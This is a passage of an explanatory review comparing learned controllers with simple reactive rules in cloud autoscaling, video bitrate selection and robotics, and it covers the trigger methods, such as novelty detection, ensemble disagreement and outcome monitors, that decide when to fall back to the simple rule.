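Taking the larger can't save money when the forecast is too high, so Bacchiani, Bravetti and colleagues tried a blend in *Proactive-Reactive Global Scaling, with Analytics* (2022). They simulated an email-processing system with twelve services. In an initial test, total latency over the day was 0.1 for an ideal autoscaler that knew the traffic an hour in advance, 13 for a reactive one that scaled all twelve services together, and 29 for a reactive one that scaled each separately.

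They then trained a small neural network on emails from the energy company Enron to predict traffic from the date and hour. On a weekday in May 2001, scaling by this forecast came close to the ideal, while the reactive autoscaler had high latency peaks and lost the most messages. Both cost about the same because they ordered nearly the same machines, an hour apart.

For a harder test, the researchers picked out traffic that the network would predict badly. The forecast alone now caused long delays when traffic was higher than predicted and wasted machines when it was lower. The blend did better in both situations. It scales for

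workload = w × measured + (1 − w) × predicted

where w is an average of the forecast's errors over the last three hours, expressed on a scale from 0 to 1. The latest hour counts three times as much as the earliest, and the middle hour twice as much. If an accurate forecast suddenly fails completely, w is 3/6 in the first hour, 5/6 in the second and 1 in the third.

Because this handover is gradual, the blend can order too little capacity. If the forecast was 300 messages and 600 arrive, the blend plans for 450 in the first hour, while a rule that uses the larger number would plan for 600. If the forecast was 600 and 300 arrive, the blend comes down to 450, while the other rule stays at 600. In the Bologna simulation, the blend led to a short delay late in the day but released many unneeded machines, which an older rule that corrected only underestimates kept.

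Bacchiani and colleagues call the hybrid the best performer of the three, but they never ran all three on the same traffic. They tested the reactive autoscaler on ordinary weekday traffic and the hybrid only on unusual traffic. The results are good evidence that adding a reactive correction to a forecast helps in novel conditions, but they don't show whether the reactive rule alone would have done just as well.

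### Retraining every half hour

Fast forecast updates reduce the need for a reactive rule. *Online Prediction System for Proactive Autoscaling* (Gao, Poghosyan et al., 2026) describes a system at Meta that fits a new model to each service every 30 minutes, uses it for one forecast and then discards it. Training and prediction together take less than half a second, and the system makes over 900,000 predictions an hour.

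Each model starts from the last four days of traffic, grouped into 192 half-hour readings. A standard method called STL separates them into a daily pattern, a slow trend and a remainder. A linear regression then uses recent changes in the remainder to predict its next change, and the system computes

forecast = daily pattern + trend + λ × (current remainder + predicted change)

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. If traffic is now 200 requests per second above its usual pattern and λ is 1, the next forecast includes all 200, plus any change the regression predicts. If λ is 0.5, it includes 100 of the 200. This term works much like feedback because it carries the latest deviation into the next decision.

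The autoscaler then adds a margin:

capacity target = forecast + α × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's errors on its training data, and operators choose α for each service. With a forecast of 1,000 requests per second, a σ of 40 and an α of 2, the autoscaler provisions capacity for 1,080.

Meta's previous system fitted a curve to daily totals and often needed a buffer of 20 to 30% above the prediction. It took 24 to 48 hours to refit after a change in traffic, while the new system adapts in two or three cycles, or 1 to 1.5 hours. Gao and colleagues report that the new system underestimates demand less often and by smaller amounts, but they give no figures. They also report that it improves efficiency by 3.6 to 4.3% and saves about 118,000 servers a day.

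The linear regression did better than a more complex model, a convolutional neural network, but only when both used STL. With STL, the average error was 6.68% for the regression and 7.23% for the network. With the old curve-fitting method, it was 8.21% for the regression and 7.53% for the network. Separating out the daily pattern properly therefore mattered more than the choice of model. The researchers also point out that complex models tend to overfit when they have only 192 readings.

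This test used nine services and the last fifth of a four-day record, or about 19 hours per service. That is very little time to observe unusual demand. The comparison also leaves out the simplest reactive forecast, that the next half hour will be the same as the last. Gao and colleagues mention this forecast and note that it can't anticipate anything, but report no error for it, so the size of the learned model's advantage over a reactive rule is unknown.

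Fast adaptation also led the system to sometimes cut capacity too far during quiet periods, which risked a shortage when demand returned. Meta added a fixed limit on each reduction, and a 5% cap worked well in practice. The cap limits the damage from one bad forecast, but it also slows justified cuts. A service that suddenly needs only half its servers takes 14 cycles, or seven hours, to release the rest.

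### Clipped surges and margins from the past

Before training, Meta's system clips any reading more than three standard deviations from the rolling mean to that limit, so that faulty data doesn't distort the model. Yuan and colleagues filtered outages out of Scryer's data for a similar reason. This makes sense in a forecast based on past weeks, because last Tuesday's outage probably won't recur next Tuesday. But in a half-hourly forecast, the latest readings are the best evidence of a surge, and clipping removes part of that evidence.

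Suppose traffic moves in a smooth daily wave between 500 and 1,500 requests per second. The mean is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 354, so clipping starts at about 2,060. A surge to 1,900 passes unchanged. If a viral event pushes traffic to 3,000 and keeps it there, the first reading enters the model as about 2,100.

The limit rises as more high readings arrive. If the system computes the mean and standard deviation from unclipped readings over the same four days as the training data, it clips the first 13 readings, which span six and a half hours. The reported adaptation time of 1 to 1.5 hours therefore probably applies to smaller changes than this one.

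The margin may also be too small, because σ measures errors on data the model has already fitted, and these tend to be smaller than errors on new data. Those errors also give no information about conditions the service has never encountered. Liu and Hu's margin, which used the errors of actual forecasts, avoids the first problem but not the second.

Services with the steadiest demand history get the smallest margins. If σ is 10 and α is 2, a service with a forecast of 1,000 requests per second has a margin of 2%. A product launch that raises demand by 15% would leave it short by 130 requests per second, while a flat 20% buffer would have been enough. The margin grows once the surge is in the training data, but that is too late to prevent the shortage. Clipping slows this growth because it shrinks the largest deviations before they are counted as errors.

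A reactive rule could cover both weaknesses, because it can use the current measurement without clipping it and doesn't need an estimate of past error. Gao and colleagues don't describe a rule that adds capacity between forecasts. As future work, they list better estimates of uncertainty and a way to tell real increases in demand from passing anomalies.

They also write that constant retraining removes the need to monitor for distribution shift, or drift. Yet their lessons from running the system include automatic alerts for rising forecast error, more frequent underprediction and stale models. Constant retraining does remove the decision about when to refit, but an alert on rising forecast error is a form of drift monitoring.

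One of their examples shows why the alerts are still necessary. The team added an input that counted "drain events", in which servers are taken out of use. It improved forecasts for some services but led to overfitting and more frequent underestimates for services without such events. Retraining every half hour could not fix this, because each new model used the same inputs.

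## Why did a simple buffer rule hold its own against learned video streaming?

The buffer rule performed about as well as its competitors because it reacts to how much video the player has stored, which falls whenever the connection is too slow, whatever the reason. Its competitors relied on crude forecasts or on training in simulated networks that differed from the real internet. The best field evidence comes from *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019), which randomly assigned viewers of Puffer, a free television website, to different methods. A neural network trained on Puffer's own traffic did better than the rule, and later learned players did better still, but those later players lost their advantage when other researchers tested them on other networks.

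### Choosing the next two seconds of video

A streaming service cuts a video into chunks of a few seconds and stores each chunk in several versions, from small and blurry to large and sharp. The player downloads chunks ahead of time into a buffer. Before each download, an algorithm chooses which version to get. If the download takes so long that the buffer runs empty, playback stalls.

Suppose the buffer holds 8 seconds of video and each chunk lasts 2 seconds. If the next chunk downloads in 3 seconds, the buffer then holds 8 − 3 + 2 = 7 seconds. If it takes 10 seconds instead, the buffer runs out and the video freezes for 2 seconds.

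Most of the forecasting players on Puffer try to maximize a score for each chunk:

score = Q − λ·|Q − Q′| − μ·max(T − B, 0)

Here Q is the chunk's picture quality, Q′ is the previous chunk's quality, T is the download time and B is the number of seconds of video in the buffer. The last term is the length of the stall. Yan and colleagues measured quality in decibels of SSIM, an index of how closely the compressed picture resembles the original. They set λ to 1 and μ to 100, so a one-second stall lowers the score by far more than any gain in sharpness can raise it. Viewers do seem to dislike stalls. *Towards User-level QoE* (2025), an analysis of 1.5 million viewing records from a commercial service, found that people were more likely to leave the longer a stall lasted, and that they tolerated stalls less when the picture was good.

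### The buffer rule

Huang, Johari and colleagues (2014), at Stanford and Netflix, proposed choosing which version of a video to request from the buffer level alone. Players at the time estimated connection speed and often got it wrong. If the connection slowed and the estimate lagged, a player could keep requesting large chunks until the buffer was empty, even though smaller ones would have arrived in time. In experiments with millions of real users, Huang and colleagues found that a player doesn't need to estimate speed once playback has settled.

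The rule sets a limit on chunk size that rises in a straight line with the buffer level. Puffer's versions range from about 200 to 5,500 kilobits per second. Suppose the rule allows only the lowest rate when the buffer holds 3 seconds or less, and any rate when it holds 13 seconds or more. In between,

limit = 200 + 5,300 × (B − 3) / 10

With 8 seconds in the buffer, the limit is 2,850 kilobits per second. Puffer's version of the rule picks the chunk with the best picture quality within that limit.

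Now suppose the buffer holds 13 seconds, the player requests a chunk at the top rate, and the connection drops to 1 megabit per second. The chunk contains 11 megabits, so it takes 11 seconds to arrive and leaves 4 seconds in the buffer. The limit is now 730 kilobits per second, which lowers the picture quality. But the next chunk arrives in about 1.5 seconds, so the buffer begins to refill and the video doesn't stall.

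Like spare replicas in autoscaling, the stored video covers the time until a correction takes effect, and it can run out. If the connection had dropped to half a megabit per second, the first chunk would have taken 22 seconds to download and playback would have frozen for 9.

Similar rules are common outside research. According to *Implementing BOLA-BASIC on Puffer* (2020), a related method, BOLA, is part of the reference player on which Akamai, the BBC, Orange and CBS based their own players. Rotman and colleagues' hybrid players also used the buffer rule as their backstop.

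### Players that look ahead

Model predictive control plans several chunks ahead. The version on Puffer called MPC-HM estimates the connection speed as the harmonic mean of the last five measurements, an average that gives extra weight to slow ones. For example, four readings of 6 megabits per second and one of 1 have a harmonic mean of 3 and an ordinary mean of 5. The player uses this estimate to find the sequence of five chunks with the highest total score, downloads the first and then plans again. MPC-HM and its more cautious variant, RobustMPC-HM, are both anticipatory controllers, but neither is learned.

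Pensieve is a neural network that chooses the version directly. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, in a simulator that replays recorded connection speeds. The network receives a reward for a high bitrate (data per second of video) and penalties for stalls and abrupt changes in bitrate. During training, it gradually becomes more likely to make choices that lead to higher rewards.

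Yan and colleagues built Fugu, which uses the same planner as MPC-HM but forecasts download times with a neural network. The network's inputs are the sizes and download times of the last eight chunks, the size of the proposed chunk, and measurements of the connection, such as the round-trip time. It estimates the probability that the download time will fall in each of 21 ranges. The researchers retrained it every day on the previous two weeks of real Puffer traffic.

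The probabilities matter because the penalty for stalling is so large. Suppose the buffer holds 4 seconds of video, and a sharp chunk would add 2 decibels of quality over a blurry one that is certain to arrive in time. The sharp chunk has a 95% chance of arriving in 1 second and a 5% chance of taking 5 seconds. Its expected stall is 0.05 seconds, which subtracts 5 points from its score. The blurry chunk is therefore the better choice, leaving aside the penalty for changing quality. A forecast that gave only the most likely time, 1 second, would favor the sharp one. In a test on real viewers, a version of Fugu with a single-value forecast stalled about five times as much as the normal version.

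### The Puffer trial

Puffer streams six television channels live from a server at Stanford to viewers across the United States. The server assigned each visit at random to one of five methods, and viewers did not know which. Random assignment removes a common problem with field comparisons, in which one method happens to serve people with better connections.

The significance results below come from the 2019 preprint, whose main analysis covers 458,801 streams and 8.5 years of video, collected between January and September 2019. The conference version, by Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), extends the trial to mid-October and corrects errors in the analysis software. It covers 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of video. The two versions share much of their data, so they are not independent trials, but the methods rank in nearly the same order in both.

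| Method | Time stalled (2019) | Picture quality (2019) | Variation in quality (2019) | Time stalled (2020) | Picture quality (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.12% | 16.9 dB | 0.68 dB | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| MPC-HM | 0.25% | 16.8 dB | 0.72 dB | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| Buffer rule | 0.19% | 16.8 dB | 1.03 dB | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.5 dB | 0.97 dB | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | 0.10% | 16.2 dB | 0.90 dB | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |

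A stall rate of 0.19% is about 7 seconds per hour of viewing, and 0.12% is about 4 seconds.

The buffer rule had significantly better picture quality than Pensieve, and their stall rates did not differ significantly. The rule stalled significantly less than MPC-HM, with no significant difference in picture quality. RobustMPC-HM stalled less than the rule but had much worse picture quality. Fugu was the only method that beat the rule on both measures.

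Pensieve did stall less than the buffer rule on connections slower than 6 megabits per second, but its picture quality was again considerably lower. These connections made up only 16% of viewing time but 82% of all stalling. The buffer rule's main weakness was that its picture quality changed the most from one chunk to the next.

The comparison with MPC-HM is the most informative about forecasting because MPC-HM and Fugu share a planner and a scoring formula. Replacing the harmonic mean with a learned forecast cut the stall rate by about half. Planning ahead was therefore worthwhile only with a good enough forecast, and a player using the harmonic mean would have done better with the simple buffer rule.

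### Fugu in an emulator and on real traffic

Yan and colleagues also trained a copy of Fugu in an emulator, in which real server and browser software communicate over an imitation network. The emulator added a fixed 40-millisecond delay and limited download speed to follow broadband measurements published by the FCC, the US communications regulator. The researchers then used this copy to stream video to real viewers in early 2019, in a comparison covering 328 days of video. It did far worse than every other method, and they call its performance "horrible".

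The copy had the same planner as the Fugu that beat the buffer rule, so the difference in performance came from the training data. A learned forecast can therefore do much better or much worse than a simple rule on the same network, and no one could have told which from its results in the emulator. In emulation, almost every method seemed to trade stalls against picture quality, with Pensieve stalling least and MPC-HM giving the best picture. On real connections, MPC-HM stalled the most, and Fugu did well on both stalls and picture quality.

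The FCC connections had a different range of speeds from Puffer's, but that was probably not the only reason Pensieve did poorly. In January 2020 the researchers retrained Pensieve on Puffer's speeds and compared it with the original version, the buffer rule and Fugu over 3.8 years of video. Yan and colleagues report in the conference version that retraining helped, but Pensieve was still significantly worse than the buffer rule. Matching the training data to the test conditions was enough for Pensieve to win in Rotman and colleagues' tests, but not on a real network.

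A record of connection speeds leaves out much of what happens on a real connection, including varying delays, competing traffic, and the effect of chunk size on measured speed. Fugu's forecast could account for some of these effects because the researchers trained it on actual downloads, each of which provided a correct answer within seconds. Pensieve learned to make decisions rather than predictions, and it needed a simulator because the log of a real session doesn't show what would have happened after a different decision.

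### Rare stalls and large samples

Reinforcement learning on real viewers would avoid the simulator, but it would be extremely slow because the results are noisy. Only 15,788 of the 458,801 streams, about 3%, had any stall. Connection speeds and viewing times also have heavy tails, so extreme values are rare but common enough to strongly affect the average. A few people who watch for hours on a terrible connection can noticeably change a method's stall rate.

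Yan and colleagues measured this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing simulated sets of streams from the ones they had observed. Even with about 1.7 years of video per method, the 95% interval for a stall rate extended 10 to 17% on either side of the mean. They calculate that it takes about two years of video to reliably distinguish two methods whose true performance differs by 15%. Earlier papers had reported gains of about that size from experiments lasting hours or days. The same difficulty arises at every step of a training process that relies on detecting small improvements from small changes to a player's behavior.

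For the same reason, the tie between Pensieve and the buffer rule does not show that they stall equally often. The trial could not distinguish their stall rates of 0.17% and 0.19%, but the true rates could easily differ by around 10% in relative terms.

Larger services can measure smaller effects. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of a method similar to Pensieve on Facebook's web video platform. According to Yan and colleagues, across 30 million streams the method achieved a 1.6% higher bitrate than Facebook's existing method, with no detectable change in stalling. That gain is small, but it was not measured against the Puffer buffer rule.

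### Was the trial fair to Pensieve?

The trial put Pensieve at a disadvantage in several ways. Pensieve optimized for a high bitrate, but the researchers judged picture quality by SSIM. The other four methods received the SSIM of every version of each upcoming chunk. Pensieve had only the average bitrate of each version, although chunks within a version vary considerably in size and quality. The researchers also had to use a version of Pensieve designed for many different videos, which its developers had tested less thoroughly than the single-video version.

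Some of the quality gap probably comes from these differences. But the buffer rule also delivered a higher average bitrate than Pensieve, so Pensieve did worse even on the quality measure it was trained to optimize. Yan and colleagues do not rule out that Pensieve could work well for similar, pre-recorded videos on familiar networks.

The results also come from a single university server. Commercial services usually send video from servers close to the viewer, and Yan and colleagues do not know whether Fugu would keep its advantage with nearby servers.

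### A learned player that won on Puffer

A later trial on the same website revises the finding about reinforcement learning. Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming*, built a player, Gelato, that was trained in a simulator, as Pensieve was. But unlike Pensieve, Gelato was optimized for high SSIM and received the size and SSIM of every version of the next five chunks.

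Patel and colleagues trained Gelato on connections recorded on Puffer in 2021. Fewer than 6.5% of these connections had an average speed too low for the highest-quality video, so a random sample would have contained few difficult cases. The researchers grouped the recordings by features such as average speed and variability, then drew from each group equally often.

Gelato ran on Puffer from October 2022 to October 2023, in a comparison that covered 58.9 years of video across all methods. It stalled 81% less than the buffer rule, and its picture quality was 0.15 decibels higher. It also stalled 78% less than a version of Fugu that had not been retrained since February 2019. These differences are far larger than the margins of error in the original trial, so the claim that reinforcement learning cannot beat a buffer rule on a real network no longer holds.

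The balanced sampling was only part of the reason. Patel and colleagues also ran a version of Gelato trained on randomly chosen recordings, which by their figures stalled nearly 60% less than the buffer rule. This suggests that Pensieve's narrower inputs and different objective held it back, although Gelato's neural network also has a different design.

Fugu also benefited from more attention to rare cases. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) reports that daily retraining on random samples reduced its stalling by only 4% over almost 900 days, compared with a version that was never retrained. The paper's method kept the samples least like the others and retrained only when the collection had changed enough. It reduced stalling by 14% with seven retrainings in nine months, but lowered picture quality by 0.13%.

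### The same players on other networks

Gelato's training data and its test viewers both came from Puffer. In *Into the Wild*, Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (2025) tested it elsewhere, putting servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai and paying 11,156 people in 93 countries to watch video from them. Each session used one of four players: the buffer rule, the 2019 version of Fugu, or one of the two versions of Gelato. The Gelato versions appear under code names, which Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in an earlier version of *Plume*.

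On Puffer in March 2025, both Gelatos still did better than Fugu, and the buffer rule came last. On the new servers, the Gelatos' stall rates were 277% and 265% higher than Fugu's. The buffer rule stalled about as little as Fugu there, but its picture quality was worse. In São Paulo, the hardest location, both Gelatos stalled more than 3% of the time.

This trial was much smaller than those on Puffer, with 510 hours of video, only 20 of them from the Mumbai server. The average session lasted less than three minutes, so the first moments, when the buffer is still filling, counted for more than in normal viewing. A threefold difference is still hard to attribute to chance, but Fugu and the buffer rule could differ substantially despite their apparent tie.

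Hoffman and colleagues also argue that Puffer has become an easier place to stream video. The 2019 version of Fugu stalled about half as much in February 2025 as in February 2019, without any retraining. They think viewers with poor connections gave up on the site. Faster home internet could have had the same effect. Either way, Puffer's recordings would include fewer of the bad connections found in São Paulo, and sampling the rare ones more often can't add kinds that were never recorded.

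Fugu coped better with the move, although its stall rate was still 86% higher in São Paulo than in Ohio. Hoffman and colleagues attribute its better result to pairing a learned forecast with a fixed planner. Before every chunk, the planner calculates the risk of a stall from the current buffer level, so a bad forecast affects one decision at a time. Gelato also receives the buffer level, but its response to a nearly empty buffer comes entirely from training.

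## How can a system tell when to hand control to the simple rule?

A system can hand control to the simple rule when its inputs look unfamiliar, when the learned model's predictions are uncertain, or when a measured outcome is getting worse. Each trigger misses some failures and raises some false alarms. In tests on a video player, triggers based on unfamiliar inputs and on disagreement among models improved performance under unfamiliar conditions but reduced it somewhat under familiar ones. In tests on robots, unfamiliar inputs often set off alarms when the robot was doing fine, while measures of uncertainty missed many real failures.

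### What a false alarm costs

A missed alarm leaves the learned controller in charge when the rule would do better. A false alarm puts the rule in charge when the learned controller would do better. Let p be the share of time in which the rule is better, b its advantage then, and a the learned controller's advantage the rest of the time. If a trigger fires in a fraction d of the bad periods and a fraction f of the good ones, adding it changes average performance by

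gain = p·d·b − (1 − p)·f·a

Suppose the simple rule is better by 40 points 5% of the time, and the learned controller is better by 10 points the other 95% of the time. A trigger that switches to the rule in 80% of the periods when the rule is better gains 1.6 points on average. If it also switches in 20% of the other periods, it loses 1.9 points, and the system would do better without it. If it switches in only 10% of them, it loses 0.95 points and is worth having.

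Novel conditions are usually rare, so the false-alarm rate can easily matter more to average performance than the detection rate. But if one missed failure could wreck a machine, the operator may reasonably accept many more false alarms.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A novelty detector compares current inputs with the training data. For example, if a video player was trained only on connections of 2 to 6 megabits per second, the detector might fire at half a megabit per second.

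A trigger that fires on unusual inputs misses any change that doesn't show up in those inputs. When a school closure keeps a family at home on a Tuesday, the date and the weather forecast look normal, so a trigger that checks only those will not fire. It will also miss a heat pump that has lost half its capacity.

A detector can also compare the wrong features. Many image detectors use the features that a classifier learned for its own task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a detector using its features could flag dogs. The detector's AUROC was 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would give 0.5. The classifier was not trained to tell dogs from cats,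 and its features barely separated them.

### An unsure model

Engineers can estimate a classifier's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigns to its answers. For a controller, they often train several copies, called an ensemble, from different random starting values and measure how much the copies' outputs differ. The outputs should be similar where training data was plentiful and may differ where there was none.

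This trigger can miss unfamiliar inputs because a model can be confidently wrong about them. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with the alarm threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed too. The trigger can also raise a false alarm when a familiar input is ambiguous. For example, a classifier can be unsure how to label a photo that shows both a keyboard and a mouse, even if its training data includes many such photos.

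More training data can make the problem worse. Disagreement within an ensemble reflects doubt about which model fits the data best, and that doubt shrinks as the data grows, even though unfamiliar inputs can still occur. In a small experiment with three classes, Li and colleagues found that this kind of uncertainty became less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs as they added familiar data. Their models only labeled images and sentences, so the percentages may not carry over to controllers.

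### A worsening outcome

The third option is to directly measure results such as stalling, errors or the distance to an obstacle. This works whatever the cause of the problem, but it acts late, which is also the main drawback of reactive rules.

A bad outcome also doesn't prove that the controller is at fault. If a connection drops to almost nothing, any video player will stall, so switching to the buffer rule gains little. A controller can also perform much worse than it could without causing an obviously bad outcome. For example, a load balancer that sends no jobs to its fastest servers may still finish every job on time while traffic is light.

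Outcomes are also noisy, so the trigger needs enough evidence. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a system that computes an upper bound on the deployed model's risk, or expected error. It switches to a fallback as soon as the bound exceeds a limit, then schedules stronger interventions. The paper tests this on medical images from different hospitals, whose equipment and procedures affect how the images look.

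Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, shows how the amount of evidence matters. If someone checks n independent predictions, then with 95% confidence the true error rate is at most

observed error rate + √(3 / 2n)

Suppose the model is wrong in 5% of the checked cases and the limit is 15%. After 50 checks, the upper bound on its error rate is about 22%, so the fallback takes over even though the model may be doing well. After 500 checks, the bound is about 10.5%, and the model stays in control. Waiting for 500 checks avoids the false alarm, but a model that had failed would stay in control for longer.

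### Three triggers on one video player

Rotman and colleagues built three versions of Pensieve, the learned video player, that differed only in what made them switch to the buffer rule. One switched when its inputs were unfamiliar, and the other two switched when the members of an ensemble disagreed. None of them used a measured outcome to decide.

- Novelty detection: At each step, the player took the mean and standard deviation of the last ten connection speeds. A one-class support vector machine, an algorithm that draws a boundary around most of the training data, then classified the latest 5 of these pairs (30 for artificial data) as familiar or unfamiliar. After three unfamiliar results in a row, the buffer rule took over.
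- Disagreement among policies: The researchers trained five copies of Pensieve, each of which gives a probability for every picture quality. They dropped the two copies furthest from the average and added up how far the other three were from it. The player switched when this sum fluctuated too much over five steps, a set number of times in a row.
- Disagreement among value estimates: The researchers trained five networks to predict the total future reward of a single copy of Pensieve. They then measured disagreement among the predictions in a similar way.

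The distance between a copy's probabilities p and the average q was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

distance = Σ p·ln(p/q)

Suppose the average gives two picture qualities a probability of 50% each, and one copy gives them 90% and 10%. That copy's distance from the average is 0.9·ln(1.8) + 0.1·ln(0.2), or about 0.37. A copy that matches the average has a distance of zero.

A trigger can look safe just because it switches to the rule often. To prevent this, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds of the two ensemble triggers so that all three versions performed equally well when training and test data came from the same source. On such data, each version did better than the buffer rule but worse than Pensieve alone.

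The 30 unfamiliar pairings came from training on each of the six datasets and testing on the other five. The researchers scored the results on a scale where 0 is choosing the picture quality at random and 1 is the buffer rule. All three triggers improved on plain Pensieve in these tests, but they did so unequally:

- Novelty detection had the best average and the best worst case.
- Disagreement among value estimates had the highest best case.
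- Disagreement among policies had a slightly better median than the other two, but a much lower worst case and an average below 0.

Rotman and colleagues suggest that several copies of Pensieve can learn different strategies that all work well, so the copies disagree even in familiar conditions. Calibrating the methods equally then requires a threshold so tolerant that it misses real shifts. The five value networks avoid this problem because they all evaluate the same policy. Novelty detection switches to the simple rule even when Pensieve would still have worked, which makes it safer but limits its best results. The detector also trained in less than eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each copy of Pensieve and four hours for each value network.

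The test was fairly easy for two reasons. First, four of the six datasets were artificial, with speeds drawn independently from a fixed distribution, so only 2 of the 30 pairs used real recordings for both training and testing. Second, the unfamiliar conditions were present from the start of each video, whereas a real connection may change halfway through.

### Robots in unfamiliar scenes

The novelty trigger did less well on robots. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) compared several triggers on a simulated task in which two robots close a box. The learned policy succeeded in 91% of familiar runs, but only 41% when the boxes had unfamiliar sizes. Each numerical trigger's threshold was chosen so that 95% of a set of successful familiar runs stayed below it.

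One of the triggers, STAC, measures how consistent the robot's plans are. The policy plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so successive plans overlap in time. STAC samples many plans at each step, measures how much their distribution has changed over the overlap, and adds up the changes during the run. A robot that keeps switching between going left and going right builds up a high total. Agia also used a vision-language model to assess the robot's progress from video.

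| Trigger | False alarms, familiar successes | False alarms, unfamiliar successes | Unfamiliar failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs (three versions) | 2–5% | 100% | 100% |
| Variance of proposed actions | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Consistency of plans (STAC) | 6% | 7% | 99% |
| Vision-language model | 11% | 5% | 69% |
| STAC and vision-language model | 14% | 10% | 100% |

The novelty triggers fired on every run with an unfamiliar box, including the 41% that would have succeeded. Their low false-alarm rates on familiar boxes did not predict this. Variance, by contrast, missed most failures.

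Unfamiliarity can still be a useful signal. In another task, pushing a T-shaped block, unfamiliar inputs happened to coincide with failure, and a novelty trigger did well. Novelty triggers can also act sooner. With unfamiliar boxes, one fired after an average of 1.6 seconds, compared with 14.7 seconds for STAC, which may be too late for a backstop to help much.

STAC often misses failures in which the robot consistently does the wrong thing. In a set of tests where most failures were of this kind, it detected only 44% of them. Adding a vision-language model raised detection to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. GPT-4o, one of the models Agia used, took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is far too slow to stop a robot that is about to knock something over.

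### Hundreds of chances to be wrong

A trigger that separates good moments from bad ones very well can still raise too many alarms over a long run. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, on five simulated tasks with 100 attempts per condition. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced its successes from 57 to 17.

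The researchers recorded the model's internal activations and fitted a logistic regression to recognize the steps just before a failure. In failed runs where a rectangle covered part of the camera image, the regression had an AUROC of 0.972. A second score, which measured how much the proposed action changed when the image moved slightly, had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing. When the researchers shifted the whole image instead, the regression's AUROC fell to 0.689.

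The first score was then used to trigger an alarm whenever it crossed a threshold twice in a row. The threshold was the 95th percentile of scores from runs with unaltered images, and each alarm lasted three steps. Even on the unaltered images used to set the threshold, there were 3.32 alarms per run.

This can happen despite an AUROC of 0.972 because the runs are long. The alarms took up about 10 steps per run, or 2.63% of the total, so an average run had roughly 380 steps. A threshold at the 95th percentile flags 5% of those steps, or 19, and requiring two in a row reduces them to about three alarms. If errors were independent, limiting false alarms to one run in 20 would require an error rate of about one in 7,400 steps. Some of the 3.32 alarms may have been correct, though, because the robot often failed with unaltered images too.

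Mahato and Ren tried three simple responses to an active alarm: substituting a placeholder action, repeating the last action, and ending the run. With the rectangle in place, there were about 10 alarms per run with the placeholder and 8 with repetition. Ending the run produced 0.91 alarms per run, so about 91 of the 100 runs stopped early. Since 17 runs had succeeded without intervention, this response probably cut short at least 8 runs that would have succeeded.

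The study reports how often and how early the alarms fired, but not whether the responses led to more completed tasks. None of the three responses is a real backstop, because none is meant to finish the task or bring the robot to a safe state. The AUROC of 0.972 is probably too high, since the researchers fitted and tested the score on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. They also report no failures in 100 runs with altered colors, which is hard to reconcile with 43 failures on unaltered images.

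One way to control false alarms over a whole run is to accumulate evidence. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, monitor a learned danger score that should not rise on average if the system is as safe as its designers calculated. At each step they compute

factor = 1 + λ × (change in danger score)

and multiply all the factors so far. The monitor chooses λ before each new measurement, small enough that no factor can be negative. The alarm sounds when the product reaches 1/α. If the danger score truly doesn't rise on average, the chance of a false alarm at any point in the run is at most α, however long the run lasts.

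For example, an α of 5% gives a threshold of 20. If every factor is 1.1, the product passes 20 after 32 steps. If the factors alternate between 1.1 and 0.9, the product slowly shrinks and no alarm sounds. This protection against false alarms delays detection and does not limit missed alarms. An alarm is evidence that the original safety calculation no longer fits, not a prediction of an accident. Cao and colleagues report that linking their monitors to a preset intervention reduced unsafe runs of a learned robot policy.

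### Looking for failures in advance

An operator can also search for the conditions in which a particular controller fails and write triggers for them. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki do this with REGUARD, a system they present in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026). They tested it on Pensieve, on Sage, which decides how fast to send data over a network, and on Park, which assigns jobs to servers.

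REGUARD looks for network conditions e that maximize

regret(e) = best reference score under e − learned controller's score under e

A separate learning program builds each scenario step by step, for example by choosing the bandwidth for the next interval. The program's reward is the controller's regret, which is high only where a better result was possible. Searching for the controller's lowest score instead would mostly turn up outages in which every method fails. The operator can restrict the search to realistic conditions.

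For Sage, the reference is the best of BBR, Cubic and NewReno, three standard methods for controlling data rates. For Park, it is the best of three simple rules, one of which sends each job to the server that would finish it soonest. Pensieve's reference is a planner that knows the bandwidth for the next few chunks of video, so it isn't a usable rule.

In the scenarios REGUARD found, Sage fell short of the achievable performance by 63.8% on average and Park by 43.5%. In ordinary conditions, the gaps were only 1.7% and 0.3%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 43–64% for all three controllers, but its detailed results show Pensieve's gap on a logarithmic scale, so the range applies only to Sage and Park.

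The failures had recognizable causes. Sage cut its sending rate sharply when bandwidth dropped, then recovered far too slowly. After one long period of low bandwidth, BBR allowed more than 1,000 packets in transit within 0.95 seconds, while Sage took 1.85 seconds to allow more than 100. In the scenarios REGUARD found, 81% of Park's decisions sent a job to a slow server while a fast one was idle.

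### From failures to threshold rules

REGUARD derives its rules in four steps:

1. It replays the bad scenarios and marks a state as risky if the regret for the whole scenario is above a limit and the reference does better from that state.
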